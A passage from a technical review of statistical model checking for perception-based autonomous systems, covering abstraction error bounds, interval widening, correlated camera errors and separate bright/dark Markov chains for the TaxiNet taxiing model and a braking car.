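Here n is the number of steps, δ is the largest distance between two points in the same cell, and V is the size of the state space. The Lipschitz constant h limits how fast the probability density of the next position can change as the current position changes. The bound grows in proportion to both n and δ.

The error bound is conservative. Suppose a vehicle on a taxiway 16 metres wide moves sideways at each step by a random distance, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The constant h is then 0.242. With cells 3.2 metres wide, the bound for a single step is 0.242 × 3.2 × 16 = 12.4, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 over nine steps would require about 56,000 cells, each 0.29 millimetres wide.

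Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues tighten the bound by using a separate constant for each pair of cells, which cuts the number in this example to roughly 11,500. Their tool can also start with a coarse grid and divide only the cells where the possible error is largest. Even so, one could never collect enough images to build a table of measured error rates for a grid of this size.

The bound does not apply to the TaxiNet model. The bound requires the next position to have a smooth probability density, but the model has no wind or steering faults, so each command takes the aircraft from its current position to exactly one next position. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues list extending the bound to such systems as future work.

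### Widening the intervals within each cell

Cleaveland and colleagues take a different approach that works from images. Their method for the braking car has three steps.

1. They divide the range of distances into bins. The bins can be equally wide or contain equal numbers of images, and they need not match the cells of the movement model.
2. They calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin, using the union bound to cover all the bins together.
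3. They widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection rate within the bin.

In the third step, they fit a logistic regression to all the images, which gives an S-shaped curve for the probability of detection at each distance. Within each bin, they subtract the curve's lowest value from its highest and extend the confidence interval by this difference at both ends. For example, if the confidence interval is 0.45 to 0.55 and the curve changes by 0.12 within the bin, the final interval is 0.33 to 0.67.

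Extending the interval at both ends by the full change in error rate across the cell ensures that it contains the true rates even when the images are unevenly spread. The images' average rate always lies between the lowest and highest true rates, so it can't be further from either one than they are from each other. In the cell with error rates of 0.1 and 0.5, that distance is 0.4. The averages of 0.18, 0.30 and 0.42 give intervals of 0 to 0.58, 0 to 0.70 and 0.02 to 0.82, all of which contain both true rates.

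Cleaveland and colleagues prove a theorem about the complete model. With at least the chosen level of confidence, the true probability that the system stays safe lies between the minimum and maximum that the model checker computes. Besides requiring a cautious movement model, the theorem assumes that the change predicted by the logistic regression is at least as large as the true change in every bin. (The last line of the printed proof adds up the bins' confidence levels, which is a slip. The union bound given earlier in the paper is the correct argument.)

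The assumption about the curve is the weak point. With distance as the only input, a logistic regression curve must either rise throughout or fall throughout. If a detector works well at 20 and 40 metres but poorly at 30, the curve will miss the dip. It will also spread a sudden drop over several bins and underestimate the change in the bin where the drop occurs. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their tests and leave theoretical analysis of it to future work.

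They also tried taking the intervals directly from the logistic regression, without measuring a rate in each bin. Those intervals contained the true rates less often than they should. The intervals describe the uncertainty about which curve fits best, and a real detector's rates may not follow any curve of that shape.

### Finer cells leave fewer images in each

Smaller bins reduce the widening but contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider. This trade-off is easy to calculate for the synthetic detector that Cleaveland and colleagues used in their first test. Its probability of detecting an obstacle x metres away is 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))), which is 0.18 at 50 metres, 0.5 at 35 and 0.95 at 5.

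The next table assumes 100 independent images per metre and ordinary 95% intervals. It applies to a bin centred on 35 metres, where the curve is steepest.

| Bin width | Images in the bin | Sampling error | Widening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 50 | ±0.139 | ±0.012 | ±0.151 |
| 1 m | 100 | ±0.098 | ±0.025 | ±0.123 |
| 2 m | 200 | ±0.069 | ±0.050 | ±0.119 |
| 5 m | 500 | ±0.044 | ±0.124 | ±0.168 |
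| 10 m | 1,000 | ±0.031 | ±0.245 | ±0.276 |

Bins about 1.6 metres wide give the narrowest interval. More images make smaller bins worthwhile. Halving the interval's width takes eight times as many images instead of the usual four, because the bins have to shrink as well. If the engineer has to divide both position and heading into bins, it takes 16 times as many.

TaxiNet's test set is too small for a very fine grid. With 101 position cells, a cell in the current far-right region would contain about 31 of that region's 629 images, and the 95% interval for an error rate of 0.24 would extend from about 0.09 to 0.39.

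The bin size that best estimates one rate may not be the best for the whole analysis. Smaller movement cells reduce the number of impossible paths in a cautious model but lengthen the computation. The engineer can choose the estimation bins and the movement cells separately, since the method doesn't require the two grids to match.

### Tests on a braking car

In both tests, the car has to stop more than 5 metres from the obstacle. When the network detects the obstacle, the controller calculates the time to collision and compares the remaining distance with the braking distance. It then chooses no braking, light braking or full braking. When the network misses the obstacle, the car does not brake in that step.

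The synthetic detector replaced the camera and network in the first test, so the true detection probabilities were known. The car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. Cleaveland and colleagues built models with different bin widths and checked whether the probability of stopping safely that they had measured in simulation fell within each model's range.

The second test was in CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To collect the 181,000 images, the car drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, starting about 210 metres away. In 500 separate braking runs, it started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed in 330 of these runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.38 for the true probability of stopping safely.

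| Detection probabilities in the model | Synthetic detector | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| plain detection rates | similar to confidence intervals only, but with narrower ranges | never contained the true value |
| confidence intervals only | contained it for very small bins | contained it for small bins |
| confidence intervals with widening | always contained it | always contained it |
| intervals from the logistic regression alone | almost the same as using the true probabilities | missed it for small bins |

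Even the model with plain rates gave a range instead of a single number, because the cautious movement model allows several possible next cells. The logistic regression did well in the synthetic test because the detector there followed a logistic curve. The regression's failure in CARLA is better evidence of how it would work on a real camera.

The full method was reliable in these tests, but its ranges were wide. Cleaveland and colleagues call the ranges for large bins in the synthetic test "quite conservative". When they added only 70% of the widening, the range still contained the true value, but the theorem no longer applies. An engineer with a real detector would also have no true value to check the range against.

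### How much the CARLA result supports

A wide range is likely to contain the true value even if the reasoning behind it is unsound, and a range from 0 to 1 always will. The CARLA test also has only one true value, for one starting distance, one speed and one obstacle. All the models with different bin widths come from the same images, so their successes are not independent confirmations.

Some error besides sampling noise and variation within bins probably contributed to the failure of the plain rates. A bin 5 metres wide contains about 4,300 images. If they were independent, a detection rate of 0.5 would have a margin of only about ±0.025, even after the union bound for 42 bins. Yet the plain rates missed the true value at every bin width, including small ones where the detection rate can hardly change within a bin.

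One candidate is the correlation between images from the same run. A simple remedy is to keep one randomly chosen image per run in each bin. The 500 images in a bin are then independent if the runs are, although the margin for a rate of 0.5 grows to about ±0.07. Images from the same run still appear in different bins, but the union bound does not require the bins to be independent.

The difference in speed is another possible explanation. The detection rates come from a car moving steadily at 6 metres per second, while the test car started at 20 and braked. A braking car tips forward, which changes the camera's view, and any motion blur is stronger at high speed. The model cannot represent either effect because its detection rates depend only on distance. To find out whether either effect matters, the engineer would need data from several speeds, including runs with hard braking.

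These other errors also make it harder to tell why confidence intervals alone were enough for small bins. The detection rate varies less within a small bin, but the confidence interval is also wider. In CARLA, bins 1 metre wide would have margins of about ±0.06 instead of ±0.025, which is enough to hide a moderate error caused by the change of speed. The synthetic test is clearer evidence for the widening step, because it had no such mismatch and intervals without widening still failed for moderate and large bins.

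### Checking one's own grid

An engineer can check how much the cells matter without using the full method. This requires the exact position for each test image, not just its cell, and a formula for the vehicle's movement.

1. Fix the duration of a step, the length of the run in seconds, the starting position and the safety limits. Keep them the same for every grid.
2. Split each cell in half and compare the error rates of the two halves. With TaxiNet's 629 far-right images, each half would have about 315, and a difference of less than 0.07 could easily be due to chance.
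3. Give more weight to the images near the inner edge of each cell, rebuild the perception table and run PRISM. Do the same for the outer edge. The difference between the two results shows how much the answer depends on where the images were taken.
4. Divide every cell into three and recalculate both the perception table and the movement table. This keeps the old boundaries, including the safety limits, and leaves one cell in the centre.
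5. Run PRISM on the new grid and compare the result with the old one. Repeat with smaller cells until the change is smaller than the confidence interval or the cells have too few images.

The engineer should divide only the true cells, because dividing the estimated ones as well would change the controller, which must stay the same throughout. TaxiNet's position table would then grow from five rows to 15 but keep its three columns for the estimates left, centre and right.

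If the result changes mainly because of a few cells, the engineer can divide only those. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) automates a similar choice for a method that bounds the size of perception errors. It uses errors from recorded runs to divide the state space into regions, then splits the permitted probability of error among them. An engineer who chooses cells this way should estimate the final error rates on separate images, because cells picked for their low error rates on one set of images will tend to have higher rates on a new set.

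If the result still changes when the images run out, the engineer should report the results from all the grids alongside the confidence interval.

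## When perception errors are not independent

The TaxiNet chain draws each estimate at random from a row of a perception table, regardless of what the network estimated elsewhere. This builds in two assumptions. Once the true cell is known, an error in the cross-track estimate says nothing about whether the heading estimate is wrong, and an error at one step says nothing about the next step. Both are doubtful for a real camera. (The TaxiNet figures in this section are calculations from the published tables unless the text attributes them to a paper, and the examples with round numbers are invented.)

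### Position and heading errors in the same image

TaxiNet estimates cross-track error (cte) and heading error (he) from the same image, so a shadow across the centre line can make both estimates wrong at once. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they "model the updates to cte and he as independent". Using a separate table for each estimate also means assuming that the error rates for position are the same whichever way the aircraft points, although an aircraft turned 30 degrees to the right has a very different view of the line.

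The two tables don't give how often particular estimates occur together. If the estimates are independent, an aircraft in state (2, 2), near right and pointing right, wrongly steers straight with probability 0.199. Without independence, the tables allow a probability from 0 to 0.45, depending on how often the pairs of estimates that lead to this command occur. Applying the same reasoning to every step gives an excursion probability between 0 and 4.9% for N = 4, compared with 0.91% under independence.

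Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest a more precise joint table for pairs of cells, but some of its 15 rows would have very few images. The far-left cell has only 398 images. If headings in each cell were distributed as in the whole test set, about 71 of these would show the aircraft pointing right. The far-right cell would have about 112 such images, and the 95% interval for an error rate of 0.24 would widen from 0.21–0.27 to 0.16–0.32. Watson and colleagues accept having fewer images per row, since their tables have one row for each complete state.

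A smaller version of the table records commands instead of estimates. The engineer looks up the two estimates for each test image in the controller table and counts how often each true pair leads to "straight", "left" or "right". Each row then has three entries instead of 15, which is enough for the chain. The engineer can also use the counts to test the independence assumption directly. For images from state (0, 0), the two separate tables give "right" in 26.6% of cases, which can be compared with the actual share. The disadvantage is that the engineer has to count again whenever the controller changes.

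### Errors that last for several steps

A trained network usually gives almost identical estimates for almost identical images, and successive images have much in common. Low sun or dirt on the lens can last for a whole run, while a building's shadow or a stretch of worn paint may last only a few metres. One step in the TaxiNet model covers roughly 5 to 15 metres of taxiway, so a short patch might affect a single estimate and a long patch might affect several.

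Recent models still leave out dependence between errors at different time steps. Peper and colleagues redraw the environment from the same distribution at every step. In the braking model of Cleaveland and colleagues, the probability of detecting the obstacle depends only on the current distance. If the detector in the CARLA simulator tended to miss the obstacle for long stretches, that could be another reason why the models with plain detection rates never contained the true probability of stopping safely.

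If errors persisted during operation, the chain would give the wrong answer even if the engineer knew every error rate exactly. Related images in the test set are a separate problem, because they make the error rates less certain.

### The bias can go either way

Suppose a failure needs three errors in a row, and the average error rate is 0.1. If the errors are independent, the probability of failure is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But suppose the rate is 0.18 in half of the runs, perhaps because of poor light, and 0.02 in the other half. The average is still 0.1, but the probability of three errors in a row is (0.18³ + 0.02³)/2, or 0.29%, almost all of it from the runs with the higher rate.

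Now suppose that a single error in 30 steps is enough to make a run fail, and the error rate is 0.01 per step. If errors are independent, 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, of runs fail. If errors persist completely, so that the network is wrong either throughout a run or not at all, only 1% of runs fail. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but persistent errors are concentrated in a few runs, and each run counts as one failure however many errors it contains.

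An excursion in the TaxiNet model takes at least three wrong commands, so persistent errors probably make one more likely, though the effect depends on which error persists. If the network estimates the position correctly but reports the heading as "left" throughout a run, the controller first steers right, which takes the aircraft from (0, 0) to (2, 2). It then commands "straight" twice, because an aircraft right of centre and pointing left would already be on its way back. The aircraft leaves the taxiway at the third step.

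The published heading table is consistent with this fault occurring in 10% of runs, because the network reports "left" in at least 10.7% of the images for every true heading. If the fault did occur that often, the excursion probability for N = 4 would be at least 10%, more than ten times the probability calculated assuming independent errors.

If the network instead reports "straight" throughout the run, an aircraft that starts in (0, 0) stays there. Even one that starts in (2, 0) weaves between the near-right and near-left cells and never leaves the taxiway. An engineer therefore can't account for persistent errors by multiplying the computed probability by a standard safety factor.

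### Gaps in detection

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, provide early evidence on how the timing of errors affects a complete driving system. They connected Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, to the LGSVL simulator and replaced Apollo's perception with the true list of surrounding objects, to which they added deliberate errors.

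In one scenario, the car follows a vehicle with an average speed of 7, 10 or 15 metres per second until they reach a red light. A Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", decides when the vehicle ahead disappears from the list. If a is the probability of going from "detected" to "missed" at each step, and b is the probability of going back, then:

- the chain spends a share a/(a + b) of the time in "missed"
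- the average gap lasts 1/b steps
- the errors are independent only if a + b = 1.

Two detectors that miss the vehicle 25% of the time can therefore behave very differently. With independent errors, the average gap lasts 1.3 frames, and the probability of missing the vehicle in ten given consecutive frames is about one in a million. With b = 0.1 and a = 0.033, the average gap lasts ten frames, and the probability of missing it in all ten frames is almost 10%.

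Piazzoni and colleagues varied the share of time spent in a state and the state's average duration, up to 10 seconds, and ran each experiment at least 30 times. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection frequency up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much stronger effect. Even when the system rarely detected the vehicle, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

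These error patterns were invented, so the experiment doesn't show how long a real detector's gaps last. The two measures are also related, because a detector that misses more frames tends to have longer gaps.

A second scenario gave the opposite result. A pedestrian crosses the road, and the system detects the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes loses track and treats the detection as a new object. It then can't calculate the pedestrian's speed, because that requires several uninterrupted frames. Safety fell as these brief interruptions became more frequent. When their probability approached 0.5, the car no longer predicted the pedestrian's path and did not brake.

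### From missed frames to a dangerous sequence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) addresses a gap in such arguments for automated driving. Tests of a detector measure errors in single frames, but a crash usually takes a sequence of errors. The paper's template first identifies driving situations in which perception errors could cause a crash, then defines the dangerous sequences for each. A formula called a linking expression computes an upper bound on the probability of such a sequence from the single-frame error rates.

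The formula can vary with the conditions. If rain causes errors in locating an oncoming car, Salay and colleagues allow the errors in successive frames to be treated as independent. An error caused by the car's reflective surface will recur in every frame, and the formula must account for this.

Their worked example uses PointPillars, a detector that reads laser scans instead of camera images, but the reasoning is the same. A car travelling at up to 40 kilometres per hour approaches a stopped car and has to brake. The calculation goes as follows:

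1. Physics and simulation show that an interruption of 0.48 seconds in braking can be enough for a crash. At ten frames per second, this is five frames.
2. The tracking software remembers a detected car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. A crash therefore needs at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames.
3. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary images and 4.5% of 67 images of crowded scenes. After an allowance for sampling error, the rates become 6.7% and 11.0%.
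4. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. With independent errors, the binomial distribution gives the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames as 0.0000115 for ordinary scenes and 0.00206 for crowded ones.
5. Weighting these by upper bounds on how often each type of scene occurs gives 0.0000998, or about one in 10,000 approaches.

Crowded scenes contribute almost nine-tenths of this, although the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them. Their contribution is large because 67 images leave a wide margin for sampling error, so more images of crowded scenes would probably reduce the bound considerably.

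Step 4 is the weak point. Salay and colleagues admit that independence fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose the detector always misses one car in 1,000. The average miss rate would hardly change, but the probability of at least 14 misses would be at least 0.001, ten times the published bound. In the extreme case, where every missed frame in the test set comes from a car that the detector always misses, the probability would equal the miss rate of about 5%, roughly 500 times the bound.

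The example makes some cautious choices. It counts any 14 misses as dangerous, even if they are too scattered for the tracking software to lose the car, and it assumes that every such sequence ends in a crash. Neither choice accounts for a car that the detector misses in every frame. Salay and colleagues propose separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars. An engineer would then need to know how common unusual cars are, and can't learn that from a test set of single frames.

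### Recent models with persistent errors

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the persistence of errors into the model of the vehicle. It studies adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and models missed detections as a two-state Markov chain in continuous time. In the basic setting, a detection gap begins at a rate of 0.5 per second and ends at a rate of 4 per second. The average gap lasts a quarter of a second, and the detector misses the car 11% of the time.

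At these rates, the independence assumption is more accurate for longer steps. If the detector is missing the car now, the probability that it is also missing it 0.1 seconds later is 0.68, far above the average of 0.11. After one second, the probability is 0.12. If the correlation between TaxiNet's errors faded this quickly, the independence assumption would be a good approximation, because a step in the taxiing model lasts at least 1.1 seconds at 5 metres per second. The assumption would still fail for a dirty lens, because the errors it causes would persist across steps.

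In a harsher test, Yan and colleagues raised the rate at which gaps begin to 3 per second, so the detector missed the car 43% of the time. Their controller kept the distance stable, while the three they compared it with did not. But the average gap still lasted a quarter of a second, so the test doesn't show how the controller would perform with longer gaps. Their theory puts a bound on the average squared error in distance and relative speed, but doesn't give a probability of collision.

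Yan and colleagues chose the rates instead of measuring them, and they list this as a limitation because real rates vary with weather, traffic and light. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds a bounded bias to the random jumps and noise. This bias can represent a network that consistently places objects too far to one side. Published measurements of how long a camera network's errors last appear to be much rarer than models of those errors.

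### Adding a condition to the chain

The most direct repair is to include the cause of the persistence as a variable. The engineer makes a separate perception table for each condition, such as a clean lens and a dirty one. The condition is hidden from the controller, which still acts only on the estimates. In the PRISM program, a new variable `c` can change while `pc` is 0, when the basic program has nothing to do:

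```
[] pc=0 & c=0 -> 0.95:(c'=0)&(pc'=1) + 0.05:(c'=1)&(pc'=1);
[] pc=0 & c=1 -> 0.20:(c'=0)&(pc'=1) + 0.80:(c'=1)&(pc'=1);
```

With these invented numbers, the bad condition (`c=1`) lasts five steps on average and applies 20% of the time. Each perception line also needs to check for `c=0` or `c=1` and use the error rates for that case. The engineer can run PRISM once for each starting condition and average the results, weighted by how often each condition occurs.

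How long the condition lasts affects the answer. In the example with error rates of 0.18 and 0.02, the probability of three errors in a row is 0.29% if the condition lasts for the whole run. It falls to 0.24% if the condition switches with probability 0.1 at each step, and to 0.1% if the chain draws a new condition at every step.

Two conditions at most double the number of states, which PRISM can easily handle. The larger burden is collecting images, since every row of every table now needs a separate sample for each condition. Someone also has to label the condition of each image, or infer it from the pattern of errors in recorded sequences. The repair covers only the conditions included in the model, so a variable for lens dirt does not account for errors that persist because of worn markings.

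*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, carries a similar hidden state from one step to the next inside a simulator. It requires only that the engineer can simulate the environment, so the hidden state can be much more detailed than a two-valued variable. The engineer then depends on the simulator to make the conditions last for a realistic time.

### Making the next estimate depend on the last one

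If the cause is unknown, the engineer can let each estimate depend on the previous one. The heading table then grows from three rows to nine, one for each combination of true heading and previous estimate. The position table grows from five rows to 15 if the previous estimate is recorded only as left, centre or right.

The program needs no new variables for this, because `he_est` and `cte_est` keep their values until the network makes a new estimate. A line that begins `[] he=0 & he_est=1 & k>1 & pc=2` applies when the aircraft is heading straight and the network's last estimate was "left". The first step (`k=1`) must use the ordinary table, because the program would otherwise treat the initial value of `he_est` as a real estimate.

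A Markov chain that tracks only whether the previous estimate was wrong can be accurate enough. In the example with error rates of 0.18 and 0.02, the probability of an error just after another error is 0.164. The chain then gives 0.1 × 0.164², or 0.27%, for three errors in a row, close to the true 0.29%. It is less accurate if a dirty lens causes errors throughout a run with occasional correct estimates in between, because the chain's error probability after a correct estimate doesn't depend on any earlier errors.

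This repair needs images in their original order, spaced one model step apart. An unordered test set can't supply them, however large it is. The repair also leaves fewer images for estimating each row. The 629 far-right images would average about 210 for each previous estimate, and some combinations might hardly occur at all.

### Taking the worst case within bounds

An engineer who can't measure error persistence can still bound its effect with an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), in which each error rate can take any value in its range at every step. The result of `Pmaxmax=?` is a valid upper bound even when errors persist, if the true error rate, given the run so far, always stays within its range.

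The range has to cover the error rate in every condition, so an ordinary confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty in an average, is not enough. With 1,000 independent images and an average rate of 0.1, the interval would extend from about 0.08 to 0.12, which contains neither 0.02 nor 0.18. With a range of 0.02 to 0.18, the upper bound for three errors in a row is 0.18³, or 0.58%, twice the true value. If some condition makes errors certain throughout a run, the upper end of the range has to be 1, and the bound will often be useless.

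*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks, without using probabilities, whether the system stays safe until a fixed time under the worst possible sequence of perception errors and disturbances. The method does not assume that the errors are independent, but it does need a limit on them, since three unrestricted estimates are enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway.

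### A test on recorded sequences

Before choosing a repair, an engineer can check whether errors persist. This check requires recordings from many runs, with the true state for each image.

1. Pair each image with the one taken one model step later in the same run. Neighbouring video frames are too close together.
2. Mark an image as wrong if its estimates lead to a different command from the correct one.
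3. For each true state, calculate the share of images that are wrong. Multiply the two shares for each pair and add up the products. The total is the number of double errors to expect if errors are independent.
4. Count the pairs in which both images are actually wrong.
5. Shuffle the marks at random among images with the same true state, across all runs, and count the double errors again. Do this 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 shuffles give a count as high as the real one, independence is unlikely.
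6. Repeat the test for images two, five and ten steps apart.

Shuffling only within the same true state is essential because an aircraft near the edge often stays there for several steps. If the network performs badly there, errors will cluster even when they are independent given the true state, as the chain assumes.

For the example with rates of 0.18 and 0.02, 2,000 pairs should contain about 33 double errors instead of the 20 expected under independence. The correlation between successive errors is only 0.07, but three errors in a row are almost three times as likely as under independence. With 100 pairs, the expected counts would be 1.6 and 1, which are too close to tell apart, so passing the test with a small sample is only weak evidence of independence.

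The last step helps in choosing a repair. If the excess of double errors disappears after a step or two, a table based on the previous estimate is probably enough. If it is about the same at ten steps as at one, the cause lasts for most of a run and needs a condition variable. The test can only detect conditions that vary within the recordings. If all the runs took place on one clear morning with a clean lens, errors could appear independent in the test but still persist for a whole run at dusk.

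## Separate chains for bright and dark conditions

Poor light can last for a whole run, and an engineer can check for it before the run begins. Watson and colleagues (2025) sorted the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and built a separate Markov chain for each. TaxiNet puts 91.25% of the bright images in the correct heading cell, but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

The accuracy for all 11,108 images together, 69.99%, describes neither set. Watson and colleagues do not give the share of dark images, but the three accuracies imply about 57%, since 0.43 × 91.25% + 0.57 × 53.87% is almost exactly 70%. (This share is a calculation, as are the averages, breakdowns and comparisons below. The failure probabilities in the two tables of results are published.)

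### What goes wrong in the dark

Watson and colleagues use joint tables for position and heading, and print four of the 15 rows and four of the 15 columns for each set.

| True state | Light | Estimated (0, 0) | Estimated (0, 1) | Estimated (0, 2) | Estimated (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) centred, straight | bright | 964 | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| | dark | 499 | 621 | 14 | 13 |
| (0, 1) centred, pointing left | bright | 4 | 233 | 0 | 2 |
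| | dark | 1 | 473 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 2) centred, pointing right | bright | 3 | 1 | 258 | 0 |
| | dark | 188 | 23 | 84 | 0 |
| (1, 0) near left, straight | bright | 45 | 39 | 3 | 475 |
| | dark | 203 | 765 | 1 | 125 |

In the dark, when a centred aircraft is heading straight, TaxiNet estimates "left" more often than "straight", so the controller steers right. When a centred aircraft already points right, TaxiNet usually estimates "straight", so the controller does not correct the heading. In bright light, the first error occurs in only 44 images and the second in only 3.

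In the 765 errors in the last row, TaxiNet mistakes an aircraft that is left of centre and heading straight for one that is centred and pointing left. These errors are less serious than they look because the correct command is "right" in both cases.

The original heading table contains 2,139 images in which TaxiNet mistook a straight heading for "left". At least 1,386 of them are dark, counting only the first and last pairs of rows above, and those rows include only 83 bright ones. The camera's position, which Păsăreanu and colleagues suggested as a possible reason why TaxiNet does better on left headings, can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same in bright and dark conditions.

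### Summarising a stretch of taxiing

A stretch, which Watson and colleagues call a scenario, has one lighting condition and a fixed number of steps (20 in the TaxiNet study). Their chains have 15 safe states and one error state. The error state covers both leaving the taxiway and turning too far, so the failure probabilities in this section include both.

For each stretch, Watson and colleagues compute a matrix A and a vector b. The entry A(s, s′) is the probability that an aircraft starting in state s survives the stretch and ends it in s′. The entry b(s) is the probability that it fails at some point during the stretch. Both are blocks of the transition matrix P raised to the 20th power:

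```
P^20 = | A  b |
       | 0  1 |
```

The bottom row belongs to the error state, which the aircraft never leaves.

Two stretches combine as (A1A2, b1 + A1b2). A1A2 describes the aircraft that survive both stretches, b1 is the probability of failing in the first, and A1b2 is the probability of surviving the first and failing in the second. Swapping the stretches generally changes the result, because the aircraft starts the second stretch wherever it ended the first.

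Watson and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has only two safe states:

```
A = | 0.6  0.2 |     b = | 0.2 |
    | 0.2  0.7 |         | 0.1 |
```

Starting from the first state, the system fails within one stretch with probability 0.2, and within two identical stretches with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. Starting from the second state, it fails within two stretches with probability 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21.

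If the starting state is uncertain, a row vector x gives the probability of starting in each state, and the failure probability is x·b. An engineer may know only some limits on x, such as that neither state in the example has a starting probability above 0.7. In the worst case, the more dangerous first state has probability 0.7, and the failure probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17 for one stretch and 0.7 × 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.301 for two. With 15 states and several limits, finding the worst x is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which the objective and all the limits are linear. Watson and colleagues solve it with Gurobi.

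The calculation can also start from a maximum acceptable failure probability. The acceptable starting distributions are then exactly those for which x·b does not exceed that maximum.

### Results for TaxiNet

Watson and colleagues compute the worst-case failure probability over two stretches for three kinds of starting condition. In the first, the aircraft is in (0, 0), centred and heading straight, with probability at least 0.9. In the second, it is in the centre cell or a near cell with probability at least 0.9, whatever its heading. In the third, it is in an edge cell with probability at least 0.9.

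| Lighting | Centred and straight | Centre or near cells | Edge cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

A single dark stretch raises the failure probability from 3% to more than 30%, even from the best starting state. The paper also reports the failure probability for each starting state, over two bright stretches and over one dark stretch. Each entry below gives the bright result first.

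| Starting position | Straight | Pointing left | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| far left (3) | 0.085 / 0.265 | 0.214 / 0.330 | 0.084 / 0.400 |
| near left (1) | 0.009 / 0.289 | 0.085 / 0.283 | 0.010 / 0.329 |
| centre (0) | 0.009 / 0.301 | 0.009 / 0.288 | 0.012 / 0.339 |
| near right (2) | 0.013 / 0.322 | 0.012 / 0.310 | 0.080 / 0.523 |
| far right (4) | 0.080 / 0.520 | 0.080 / 0.512 | 0.221 / 0.829 |

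An aircraft that certainly starts in (0, 0) fails over two bright stretches with probability 0.009. The linear program keeps 90% of the starting probability there and places the other 10% in the worst state, at the far right and pointing right, where the failure probability is 0.221. The published figure is therefore 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.221 = 0.030, and almost three-quarters of it comes from the allowance for a bad start.

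The same allowance helps explain why "dark, then bright" is worse than "bright, then dark". An aircraft that begins near the edge in bright light usually has time to return to the centre before it gets dark. If it begins there in the dark, the bright stretch often comes too late to help. The difference is largest for the second kind of start, 0.570 against 0.371, because that start includes an aircraft in the near-right cell that points right.

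Watson and colleagues wrongly label the last column of the results as a start on the far right, when the numbers fit a start on the far left. From the far right, pointing right, the aircraft fails in the first dark stretch alone with probability 0.829. A 90% chance of that start would give a failure probability of at least 0.746 for either sequence that begins in the dark, but the published values are 0.455 and 0.613. For two bright stretches, the far-left values give 0.9 × 0.214 + 0.1 × 0.221 = 0.215, which matches the published value. The starting side makes little difference in bright light, but starting on the far right is much more dangerous in the dark.

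If an operator will accept a 5% risk over two bright stretches, the second table gives seven acceptable starting states: all those in the centre and near cells, except where the aircraft is off-centre and pointing further outwards. No start meets that limit for even one dark stretch. The safest start in the dark is in the far-left cell, heading straight, presumably because the network's errors in the dark push the aircraft right, towards the centre.

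### What pooling hides

In the last row of the results, the chain redraws the lighting at every step, with bright and dark in the same proportions as in the test set. A pooled table has the same effect. The resulting probability of 0.307 is ten times that for constant bright conditions and a little over half that for constant dark conditions.

On average, pooling made the system look neither much safer nor much more dangerous than it is. Suppose the light stayed the same throughout each run and 57% of runs were dark, matching the estimated share of dark images. The weighted average of 0.030 for bright runs and 0.551 for dark runs would then be 0.326, compared with a pooled result of 0.307. A dark share of 53% would give 0.307. For the other two starts, the 57% share gives averages of 0.437 and 0.441, compared with pooled results of 0.462 and 0.399. Pooling therefore raises one figure and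 lowers two, none by more than about four percentage points.

Pooling hides the difference in risk between bright and dark conditions. The pooled figure of 31% overstates the risk of a daylight taxi run, and it should not be used to justify a night run, for which the model gives 55%. Separate chains also let the engineer replace the test set's share of dark images with a realistic one. If 10% of runs were dark and the rest bright, the average risk would be 8.2%.

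The close agreement between the two averages is partly luck, because persistent errors can raise or lower the failure probability. If the light changed at random between the two stretches but not within them, the average would be 0.353, higher than with constant light or with light redrawn at every step.

### A large difference from the original chain

Watson and colleagues' pooled probability of failure is 31%, despite the 10% allowance for a bad start. The original TaxiNet chain gives a much higher probability, about 57%, for either kind of failure over 38 steps from a centred start. The 38 steps match the number of movements in two stretches in their PRISM program.

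Different images can't be the reason, because the bright and dark counts for the three centre states together include 3,440 images that TaxiNet placed in the centre, the same number as in the original table. Watson and colleagues adapted the original PRISM model but do not reprint its controller and movement rules, so they may have changed them.

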